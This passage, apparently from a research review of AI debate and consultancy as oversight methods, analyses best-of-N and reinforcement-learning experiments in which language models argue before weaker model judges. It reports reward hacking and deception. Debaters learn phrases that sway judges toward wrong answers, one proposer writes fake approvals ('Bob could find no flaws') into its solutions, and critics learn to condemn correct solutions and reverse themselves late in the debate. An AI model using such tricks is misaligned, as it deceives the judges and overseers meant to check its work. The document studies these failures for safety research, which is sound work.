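The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below *r*. Their difference is the probability that the best argument drawn has rank *r*. An experimenter can use this formula to calculate the effect of different values of *n* from a single pool. The results for a pool of 50 arguments are as follows.

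| Argument kept | One draw | Best of 4 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most persuasive one | 2% | 8% | 18% | 33% |
| Any of the top five | 10% | 34% | 65% | 88% |
| Any of the bottom 25 | 50% | 6% | 0.1% | less than 0.001% |

Selection therefore removes weak arguments quickly, as long as the model sometimes writes better ones. It can correct the false-side handicap when a model is occasionally reluctant to defend a false answer, but does little when the reluctance is nearly constant. If a model's attempts are independent and it concedes in 30% of them, all four attempts in a best-of-4 sample are concessions less than 1% of the time. If it holds back in 99% of them, there is an 85% chance that it holds back in all 16 of a best-of-16 sample.

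Best-of-10 selection also rarely finds tricks that the model seldom produces. A deceptive argument that the model produces once in 1,000 samples appears among 10 draws about 1% of the time. Best-of-10 cannot use it more often than that, even if it would fool the judge every time, because choosing among *n* draws raises an argument's probability by at most a factor of *n*. To make the trick appear in half of all debates, the experimenter would need about 700 draws per argument.

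Training can make the trick common much sooner because the gains accumulate. For example, a model could learn to imitate its own best-of-10 arguments, and the experimenter could then repeat the process with the new model. If the trick always scores highest, its frequency rises from 0.1% to 1% after the first round, 9.5% after the second and 63% after the third.

### More persuasive debaters and consultants

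Khan and colleagues scored arguments with GPT-4 Turbo, which was also their main judge and had not read the story either. The two debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's real argument was not available. Instead, they showed the scoring model each candidate beside a placeholder: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The score was the log-probability that the model would pick the candidate's answer. The method therefore selected arguments for how persuasive they were against almost no opposition.

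Selection helped weaker debaters most clearly. With GPT-4 Turbo judging, GPT-3.5 Turbo choosing from 16 arguments beat its ordinary version in 77% of debates, and Claude 2.1 choosing from 4 did so in 60%. GPT-4 Turbo's gains levelled off, with its best-of-16 version beating its best-of-8 version only 50.4% of the time.

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, and the trend held even among just the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo. Versions of one model share honesty training, so comparing them gives better evidence than comparing many different models. The result suggests that moderate pressure to win does not simply strengthen false arguments.

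The reverse happened in consultancy, where selection helped consultants arguing for false answers more than those arguing for true ones, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so selection has more room to improve the arguments for incorrect answers, where it allows deceptive approaches to be tried. If so, selection removed part of the disadvantage of arguing for a false answer. The same thing may have happened in debate but been more than offset by the opponent's replies and better evidence for the true answer.

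The consultancy result has a weakness, however. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge believed consultants about 90% of the time. With a judge that trusting, accuracy has little choice but to fall. Let *w* be the consultants' win rate, averaged over true and false answers. When *w* is above one half,

judge accuracy ≤ 1.5 − w.

Accuracy cannot exceed 60% when consultants win 90% of the time, even if the judge believes every truthful consultant. As the win rate approaches 100%, accuracy must approach 50%. Truthful consultants who already win most of the time also have less room to improve. This arithmetic accounts for part of the contrast with debate, which has no such limit because one side's win in self-play is the other's loss, so the average win rate stays at 50%.

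Khan and colleagues also tried scoring arguments with GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without chat training, while keeping GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was lower than when GPT-4 Turbo did both. At this level of selection pressure, choosing arguments to suit the judge's own preferences helped the judge find the truth. Accuracy also rose with debater strength for two judges that were not used for scoring.

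Persuasiveness did not carry over fully from one judge to another. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 77% win rate against its ordinary version fell to 73% when Claude 2.1 judged and 64% when GPT-3.5 Turbo judged. The difference was larger with human judges. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two weaker debaters, a best-of-4 Claude 2.1 and a best-of-16 GPT-3.5 Turbo. Model judges had rated the two 139 Elo points apart, but human judges got very similar results with both. Arguments selected for a model's approval may therefore not be the ones that would persuade a person.

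### Choosing among four arguments

Kenton and colleagues (2024) generated four arguments at each turn and asked the debater model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to pick the most persuasive. They chose this method because they could not obtain the log-probabilities that Khan and colleagues had used, and because they thought it more principled to compare the arguments with one another than with a placeholder. They had the debater make the choice because they expected it to be the strongest judge available.

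Using a single sample instead of best-of-4 did not substantially lower judge accuracy, although selection appeared to raise the debater's Elo rating. Kenton and colleagues call this a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method, because best-of-N is meant to approximate training.

This is a very weak sign. Best-of-4 applies little selection pressure, and three of the four judges were weaker models whose preferences may have differed from Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Accuracy would also stay the same if selection strengthened true and false arguments equally, because ratings would rise without changing the gap between the sides. Or two changes could have cancelled out, with selection increasing the truth advantage and reducing the false-side handicap by the same amount.

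### Optimising each player separately

Arcadia Alignment made the most thorough use of the method in 2026. It measured proposer accuracy, whereas the two 2024 studies had measured judge accuracy, and it varied the pressure on each player separately.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic and Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model, as the judge. For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions. The critic wrote 50 critiques of every solution, and the proposer wrote 20 rebuttals to every critique. Each question took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. The judge answered with a single "yes" or "no" whether the solution was correct, and its probability of "yes" became the score.

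The calculation starts at the end of the debate and works backwards. In the version without rebuttals, it has four steps:

1. For each solution, rank the critiques by how far they lower the judge's score, and give each one the probability that best-of-*m* would select it.
2. Average the judge's scores using those probabilities, which gives the solution's expected score against that critic.
3. Rank the solutions by their expected scores, and give each one the probability that best-of-*n* would select it.
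4. Add up the probabilities of the correct solutions to get proposer accuracy.

Raising *n* increases the selection pressure on the proposer, and raising *m* increases it on the critic. When *m* is 1, the critic is an ordinary prompted model.

The main tests used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong but sometimes got right. They came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs).

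With no critic, the proposer only had to satisfy the judge. On the puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points between one sample and best-of-20. On the programming problems, the judge approved more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. This judge hacking happened without any change to the model's weights.

A hypothetical pool of 50 solutions, 20 of them correct, shows how selection can produce this effect. The judge ranks five convincing but wrong solutions first, then the 20 correct ones, then the other 25 wrong ones. In the second row of the table, a critic has exposed the errors in the five convincing solutions, so the judge ranks them last.

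| Judge's ranking | One draw | Best of 4 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five convincing errors at the top | 40% correct | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| The same errors at the bottom | 40% correct | 87% | 99% | over 99% |

In the first row, mild selection helps because the judge is right about most solutions, but strong selection hurts because the judge is wrong about the ones it rates highest. Comparing only a single draw with best-of-4 would not reveal the harm from stronger selection.

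In the real experiment, adding a critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised accuracy on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, Arcadia Alignment gave a proposer without a critic as many thinking tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean. The general trends also held on 30 questions chosen at random from those the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

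The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, which updated the weights, is consistent with this result. It found that adding an opponent reduced judge hacking.

### Does the critic need to improve too?

Debate as a two-player game assumes that both players improve, but Arcadia Alignment found no detectable overall gain from this. Once a prompted critic was present, choosing its best critiques or the best rebuttals made almost no difference to proposer accuracy. If this held in training, developers could train only the proposer, against an ordinary prompted critic.

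The effect varied between questions, which the average does not show. On five of the ten programming problems, a more strongly selected critic helped, usually because it offered a numerical counterexample. On another, it made things worse, because even the best critiques did not contain a counterexample.

One of the successes is less reassuring than it looks, because a strong critique reached the right verdict through a miscalculation. The problem is to find the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a tree with N arms of M points each, starting at the centre. The proposer's formula, N·M·(N·M + N − 1), is wrong. For two arms of one point each it gives 6, but the correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first point and, on average, four more to reach the other. A weak critique tried this case, miscalculated the answer as 6, and concluded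 that the formula matched by accident. The judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. The strong critique tried the same case, miscalculated the answer as 4, and claimed a counterexample, and the score fell to 0.

Arcadia Alignment presents the strong critique as a successful calculation, but both critiques got the sum wrong. Selection favoured the critique whose mistake contradicted the formula, and this helped only because the formula was wrong. If the formula had been correct, the same selection would have favoured a false counterexample. The critic was instructed not to concede, so it attacked correct solutions as well as incorrect ones. Improvements in its attacks on each may have cancelled out in the averages.

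A follow-up analysis of the experiment compared two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, which makes the scores less noisy, had a large effect. Picking the harshest critique had little effect, except on programming problems with a rebuttal round. The "unoptimised" critic in the main results already benefited from averaging, so its success does not mean that a single prompted critique would do as well.

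The null result is weak evidence about trained critics for three other reasons. Estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques, so the experiment could not detect small gains. The questions may have been too easy to require a stronger critic, and selecting from ten draws may not have strengthened the proposer enough to defeat an ordinary critic.

To save money, Arcadia Alignment also switched off the debaters' hidden reasoning. The critic therefore had to search for flaws in text the judge could read, and it often raised and withdrew several before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it. A critic that could reason privately might have gained more from selection. The judge also had to answer in one token, but letting it reason on the programming problems changed little except to raise accuracy when there was no critic.

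### Does selection predict what training would do?

Experiments that leave a model's weights unchanged fall into three groups, according to how much they can show about training.

| Method | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Run debates and record the results | The prompted critics of Elasky and colleagues | How the model behaves before training, and which behaviour the judge would reward first |
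| Draw many samples and favour the winners | The best-of-N experiments | How behaviour might begin to change, within what the model already does fairly often |
| Push the model towards winning through its prompt | Rewriting prompts to raise win rates, or showing a model the results of its earlier debates | Where stronger pressure might lead, though the model adapts in a different way |

Elasky and colleagues measured a fall in wrong approvals, which is useful to know before training starts but does not show what the critic would learn. Khan and colleagues combined the last two methods by revising their prompts to raise win rates and then applying best-of-N. The third method can bring out behaviour that sampling would rarely find. In one informal trial, models that saw the results of earlier debates began to reason openly about how to persuade the judge, though the researchers thought this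 looked different from what reinforcement learning would produce.

The mathematical case for using best-of-N is fairly strong. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* (2024) shows that best-of-*n* gives essentially the same distribution of outputs as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a suitably rescaled reward. In that kind of training, the model earns a reward and pays a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal result multiplies each argument's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). Best-of-*n* multiplies it by about

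n × q^(n − 1),

where *q* is the share of the model's own arguments that this one outranks. The two agree if the reward is log *q* and β is 1/(n − 1). Best-of-10 therefore corresponds to training with a penalty weight of one ninth. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, use the connection in the other direction and train a model to reproduce its own best-of-N outputs.

The equivalence doesn't show how much a real training run would change the model. A developer can set the penalty much lower or leave it out, and continue for hundreds of steps. Training on one question also affects how the model answers others, so a phrase that impresses the judge on every topic would become a habit. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, which has to come up with the phrase again for each question. Critics in one 2026 training run learned a general habit of this kind, attacking correct solutions in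 emphatic language.

Readers of Khan and colleagues' study disagreed about how well best-of-N stands in for training. One had expected "more persuasive" to mean that the debaters had learned from the judge through gradients, which training uses to adjust weights, and thought the results generalised much less without them. They accepted that an experimenter could not calculate gradients through a human judge anyway. Someone replied that best-of-N was "a really good approximation" of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Another person thought it was a reasonable approximation of moderate training, but expected real training to apply much more pressure and spread the debaters' ratings more widely.

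The more cautious reply fits the mathematics better. Arcadia Alignment takes a similar view, citing a finding by Gao and colleagues that accuracy and win rate follow a similar curve under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning going further along it. It therefore expects the slope of its curves to be more informative about training than the accuracy they reach, and warns that the relationship is less simple with two players. It also treats success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to succeed in training. Even the claim that it is necessary is doubtful, because training might teach a truthful debater or critic skills that it almost never shows in 50 samples.

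The trend in accuracy can also reverse as selection gets stronger. In the hypothetical pool with five convincing errors at the top, accuracy peaks at best-of-3 and then falls. One of the researchers on Khan and colleagues' study thought that human debaters who knew their judge was a language model would probably try strange adversarial strategies. The researcher would not have been surprised if these strategies broke the link between persuasiveness and judge accuracy.

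## Training debaters on answers assigned to them

If a model argues badly for false answers because it is unwilling or unpractised, rewarding it for winning from both sides should improve those arguments. Two studies tested this by assigning models answers and training them to win. Both used two-option questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The models are several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest, but no later experiment comes closer to showing how practice affects arguments for false answers.

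### Claude 2 and a judge that also learned

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 by reinforcement learning. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Each debater therefore wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Before training, Radhakrishnan checked that the prompted model could argue reasonably for wrong answers and did not refuse.

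The judge's verdict set the reward. If *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer, the debaters received

true side: log(p / (1 − p)); false side: −log(p / (1 − p)).

When *p* is 0.75, for example, the true side earns 1.10 and the false side loses 1.10. Radhakrishnan also added a reward from a model that predicts which responses people prefer, but later found it unnecessary.

Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and best-of-N selection raised them further. After reading roughly 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, Radhakrishnan thought the debaters were learning to find the best evidence for whichever answer they were assigned.

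One published debate by the strongest debater is about where a character called Dan took another, Blote, in a flying carrier. The correct answer is a prison, because the carrier passes through a barred door into a place "where they do time". The debater assigned the false answer argues for a time machine factory. It gives three verified quotations, including a directory entry for "Time, Incorporated", and never mentions the barred door or concedes anything. Its opponent quotes the barred door, but the checking tool marks the quotation as unverified, which gives the judge a reason to ignore it.

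Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and to 77.7% after 50. A "blind" judge, which trained on the same questions but received no arguments, stayed at about 67%.

Most of this rise came from what the judge learned, because each version of the judge assessed the same pool of debaters. When debaters faced copies of themselves, their skill had no strong effect on accuracy. The true and false sides must therefore have improved by similar amounts, though a growing truth advantage and a shrinking handicap could have offset each other. Radhakrishnan plotted ratings separately for the two sides but did not discuss which gained more.

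Initial experiments with a fixed judge produced a clear case of judge hacking. The debater learned to begin its arguments for the wrong answer by granting that the correct one might look right "at first glance", which made the judge more likely to choose the wrong answer. Training the judge in parallel solved the problem, probably because a judge trained on the correct answers can learn that a phrase used only with wrong answers is a sign of one. This remedy requires questions with known answers, but people won't know the answers to the problems that debate is meant to help with.

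### Llama 3 and a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while their debaters trained, so any change in its accuracy came from the debaters. They prepared the models in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, so that its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. This became the judge. Before fine-tuning, it had agreed with consultants 72% of the time.
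2. They trained Llama 3 8B to imitate 2,574 speeches, taken from 97 debates between people and 335 between copies of GPT-4 Turbo.
3. The resulting model debated itself over two turns. One debater wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, which produced four versions of the debate. A speech's score was the judge's confidence in that debater's answer, averaged over the versions containing the speech.
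4. The model learned to favour the higher-scoring speech in each pair. The researchers then generated more debates with the improved model, added them to the data, and repeated the training from the stage-two model.

The last stage uses direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The standard version records only which text won. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches have scores *r*₀ and *r*₁, the model should prefer the first with probability

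s(7(r₀ − r₁)),

where *s* is the logistic function. Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a target of 67%, so a small difference in the judge's confidence leads to only a mild preference.

The fully trained debater beat the stage-two model 82.5% of the time. It won an estimated 67% of debates against an average checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), compared with 31% for the stage-two model. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small but statistically clear gain on 433 test questions.

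The researchers compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaging accuracy over all checkpoints:

| Format | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
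| Debate | Both debaters' speeches, including replies | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy comes from judges seeing a case for each answer. Replies seem to add little, because judges were just as accurate with one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply. The study is therefore weak evidence that trained debaters expose lies. The debaters did learn to use more evidence, and the fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the stage-two model did.

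Training against an opponent seemed to help. In the one-turn format, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the models were trained. During the second half of training, every debate checkpoint led to more accurate verdicts than every consultancy checkpoint except the last.

### How much each side gained

Arnesen and colleagues do not report separate win rates for correct and incorrect answers, but their other results allow a rough estimate of how much debaters improved at arguing each. An 82.5% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. When accuracy is near 77%, a rise of 4 percentage points corresponds to an increase of about 40 points in the correct side's advantage. If debaters gained 270 points on average, and 40 more for correct answers than for incorrect ones, they gained about 290 points when arguing correct answers and about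 250 when arguing incorrect ones.

The figure of 270 is probably too high for a single debate, because a debater won a matchup by averaging higher confidence over two debates with the answers swapped. Halving it gives gains of 155 and 115. Either way, practice made the false side much more persuasive, and the true side improved slightly more.

This makes the rise in accuracy more encouraging than a similar difference between prompted models. Both sides practiced equally, with three pairs of speeches per side on each question in each round of training. Rewarding a model for winning is unlikely to make it more reluctant to defend false answers. The advantage of arguing for the true answer must then have grown enough to outweigh any loss of that reluctance and any new tricks the model learned for defending false answers.

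To help separate truth from belief, the researchers also asked the stage-two model which answer it would choose to defend, and split the results by its choice. It chose the correct answer on 66% of questions.

| Answer the model would choose | Debate | Double consultancy | Ensembled consultancy | Single consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82.5% | 82.2% | 79.2% | 73.5% |
| Incorrect | 65.7% | 62.0% | 59.3% | 56.7% |

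In the second row, the debater with the true answer was arguing against the model's own choice, yet it won about two-thirds of the debates. Reluctance to argue against one's own view cannot explain this result, because that reluctance would have hurt the debater with the true answer.

These figures also give an upper limit on *b*, the log-odds a debater loses by arguing against its own belief, using the calculation described earlier. The debate results correspond to log-odds of 1.55 and 0.65, and half the difference, 0.45, is the upper limit. At that limit, removing the reluctance would leave the judge right on 75% of questions in both groups, compared with 77% overall, so reluctance accounts for at most about two percentage points of accuracy. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because a model fine-tuned to defend assigned answers may not choose reliably, and questions placed in the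 wrong group would make the two groups look more alike.

Accuracy also rose with debater strength in both groups. If the gain had come from growing reluctance to argue against the model's own choice, accuracy would have fallen in the second group.

The comparison starts with a model already trained to imitate people and GPT-4 Turbo arguing for both true and false answers. That training may have removed much of the handicap before the measurements began. The 4-point rise therefore does not show how accuracy changes when an ordinary chat model first learns to argue for falsehoods.

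### What trained consultants learned

Consultancy training also made models more persuasive. Consultants convinced the judge 36% of the time before training and about 50% afterwards, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. If accuracy was 68% at both points, we can calculate from these figures how often the judge believed each kind of answer. The last row gives the agent score difference introduced earlier, using these shares in place of the judge's probabilities.

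| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge convinced, over both kinds of answer | 36% | 50% |
| Judge convinced of true answers | 54% | 68% |
| Judge convinced of false answers | 18% | 32% |
| Approximate agent score difference | 1.10 | 0.75 |

False answers became almost twice as convincing, but accuracy stayed the same because true answers gained the same number of percentage points. The relative advantage of arguing honestly fell by about a third. Consultancy can therefore look safer with a prompted or lightly trained consultant than it would be after more training.

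The consultants' skills were also more specific to the judge. By the end, 98% of the material quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged instead, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

### Limits and later runs

Neither study put much pressure on its debaters. Radhakrishnan reports results up to 50 steps of reinforcement learning. Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds, updated only a small set of added weights, and penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With their settings, and ignoring a small extra term in the loss, the earlier factor e^(reward/β) for ideal training becomes

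e^(14r),

where *r* is the speech's score. A speech that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes about four times as likely relative to it. A trick that appears once in 1,000 speeches and scores 0.3 above the rest would rise to about 6%, compared with about 1% under best-of-10.

Both studies also used stories hidden from the judge, so their results may not carry over to problems where everyone sees the same material. Radhakrishnan proposed a more demanding test that trains the judge and debaters together on several tasks with known answers, then freezes the judge and lets the debaters practise on a new task.

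In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) used code instead of stories. They trained GPT-4o debaters and a GPT-4o mini judge to decide whether a program met its specification. Each problem had two solutions, and they inserted a subtle bug in one of them. Over eight rounds, the models learned from their own earlier debates. With debate, accuracy was modestly higher than for a judge trained alone. The largest gains, about 11%, came from other protocols, in which the judge questioned either one model or two models with a shared goal.

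The judge in this experiment learned from labelled examples, so its accuracy does not show what the debaters contributed. It also rejected too many programs from the start, and training made this worse because the data included only debates it had judged correctly. Hammond and Adam-Day did not test debaters that choose their side.

More recently, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, optimised assigned-side debaters by evolving prompts for Qwen 2.5 models, without changing the models' weights. They started with 35 debating strategies in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the less successful half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. In one run, rational strategies led for most generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last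 two.

Every strategy had to defend both correct and incorrect answers, so the success of deception does not mean that false answers were winning. Higher-rated strategies generally led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89 in one test. But that test used only ten questions, and it included a family of strategies that Reedi and colleagues bred to lose. Including such weak debaters makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

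### What the reward leaves out

A debater with an assigned answer can change its argument but not its answer, so training never rewards it for answering truthfully. Under Radhakrishnan's reward formula, for example, the two sides' rewards cancel out in self-play, so the average reward from the judge is always zero. Copies that lead the judge to the truth every time therefore earn the same on average as copies that leave the judge guessing.

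The truth can still be easier to defend. With *p* at 0.75, the true side's reward is 2.2 higher than the false side's. A debater free to choose could gain that difference by switching to the true answer, but an assigned debater can't. In Arnesen and colleagues' method, the training signal doesn't include this difference, because each comparison is between two speeches for the same answer. The model learns which argument is best for the missionaries and which is best for the money, but not that the missionaries are the better answer.

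A debater trained on assigned answers spends half its practice learning to convince the judge of something false. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that this training at least partly teaches a strong model to mislead a weaker one. It is useful for testing a judge because it produces a debater that is willing to lie and practised at it, which prompted experiments lack. The judge's verdicts could also serve as rewards for a different model that chooses its own answers.

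The safety case by Buhl and colleagues, however, needs a game where no dishonest answer would earn a debater more than an honest one. Assigned-side training cannot provide this on its own, because the condition applies to a choice between answers, and the experimenter makes that choice for the debater. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its answer.

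## Training a proposer against a critic

In 2026, two groups trained models that choose their own answers. A proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic responds to the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the final answer is right. Both groups gave the proposer and critic opposing rewards. In the larger experiment, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the critic earns 1 − *r* when the proposer earns *r*. A proposer can earn more by changing its answer, an option the debaters trained on QuALITY stories did not have.

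### The critic's false side

Nobody assigns an answer in this design, but the critic's position is still fixed because it gets more reward when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is correct. The critic is therefore on the false side whenever the proposer is correct.

Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct, *a* the judge's acceptance rate for correct solutions, and *f* its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The average rewards are

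proposer: pa + (1 − p)f; critic: p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − f).

Lowering *a* by one percentage point raises the critic's reward by *p* points, and lowering *f* by the same amount raises it by 1 − *p* points. Progress against correct solutions is therefore worth three times as much as equal progress against wrong ones when the proposer is right 75% of the time, and 19 times as much when it is right 95% of the time. The critic has more to gain from deception as the proposer improves, although wrong solutions should remain easier to attack because they contain real errors.

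The proposer's incentive to be correct is *a* − *f*, the extra reward that a correct solution earns over a wrong one. A critic that lowers both rates by the same amount reduces the proposer's reward without changing this incentive.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they consider the protocol to be working correctly when it lies. A developer would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. However, a single model plays both roles in their experiment, so the model a developer would deploy has also practised misleading a judge.

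### Better solutions and worse verdicts

The smaller experiment used Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. Each training step included eight debates on each of 64 problems. The critic had one turn in the short format, and the long format added a reply from the proposer and a final turn for the critic.

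Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, proposers trained in either debate format were more accurate than one trained against the judge alone, but less accurate than one trained on the true answers. With a second copy of Qwen3-30B as judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could classify nearly all solutions correctly before training.

The judge's verdicts got worse over the same period. In the long format, the Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge showed the same trend more gradually. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language, for example by calling it an inadequate proof. In the long format, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right and then declared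 it incorrect in its final turn. The proposer had already used its only reply, before there was any objection to answer.

A proposer can still learn from a judge in this state. The training method compares each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose half the attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.7, and correct attempts earn 0.2 more on average. If the critic's attacks cut the acceptance rates to 30% and 10%, the average reward falls to 0.2 and correct attempts earn 0.1 more. The signal is half as strong, but it still favours correct solutions.

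The researchers attributed the spurious critiques to the critic having no incentive to be honest and speaking last. They suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both debaters write their final statements simultaneously. Simultaneous statements would prevent the late reversals, but the critic would still have the same reason to attack correct solutions. The penalty addresses that reason, but someone has to decide which critiques are spurious. The proposer gains by calling all of them spurious, so the decision would probably fall to the judge that the critic had already fooled. The researchers were unsure whether these kinds of fixes would make the protocol robust or only uncover subtler failures.

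These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers worked harder on the debate prompts than on those for the proposer-only baseline. They also did not compare the trained critic with one that stayed fixed during training. It is therefore unclear whether training the critic helped the proposer, especially since Arcadia Alignment found no significant gain from optimising the critic in its best-of-N experiment.

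### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues used a larger model and harder problems. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both proposer and critic, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge could solve about 67% of the new problems by itself. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

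Both players reasoned privately before writing. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and *r* was the share of votes that accepted it. Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the penalty grew the further they exceeded it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
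|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training on true answers. The gain of two percentage points is modest and comes from only four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

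The paper gives more weight to what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. In real use there would be no answer key to show when accuracy had peaked, so a developer could easily train past that point without noticing.

To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong solutions, then

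MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A hypothetical set of 80 correct and 20 wrong solutions shows why this measure is useful.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% | 0.50 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 80 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 82% | 0.29 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 40% | 0.25 |

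Accuracy hardly changes when the proposer fools the judge, but the MCC drops in both cases. In the real experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

The proposer trained without a critic began to write imaginary approvals into its solutions, from the judge and from Bob, an opponent mentioned in its instructions. It did this in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

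One of these solutions concerned a boss who adds nine numbered letters, one at a time, to the top of a secretary's pile. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer reasoned that any of the first seven letters might remain and that letter 9 would come next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. It added that Bob could find no flaws and that this was an "easy win". The judge agreed. The answer was wrong because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after typing some of the remaining letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing over all the sets of remaining letters gives 704.

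Tricks like this carry over easily from one problem to another. The difference in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller for models trained against the judge than for the model trained on true answers. This contrast was even greater when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

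The proposer fooled the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side than when it saw one, so debate's benefit probably depends on what the critic says and not just on having something to compare.

To check whether the proposer and critic were still learning, Kenton and colleagues also matched each version of one against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the proposer at about 40%. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. These results are some evidence that training had settled, but they don't rule out a better strategy that neither player tried.

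### From concessions to bluffs

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training. This is the most direct evidence available that a prompted model's reluctance to argue for a false verdict can disappear when the model must do so to win.

The change happened even though the critic's default instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. The critic had to explain the error that changed the answer if the solution was wrong and confirm the solution if it was right, and misleading the judge counted as a failure. An alternative set of instructions called for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic never to suggest that the solution was correct. Critics trained under either set became adversarial in the same way.

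A critic that confirms a correct solution usually earns very little, because the judge will probably accept the solution. An objection that wins even one of the eight votes earns more. The reward therefore favoured objecting in every debate about a correct solution.

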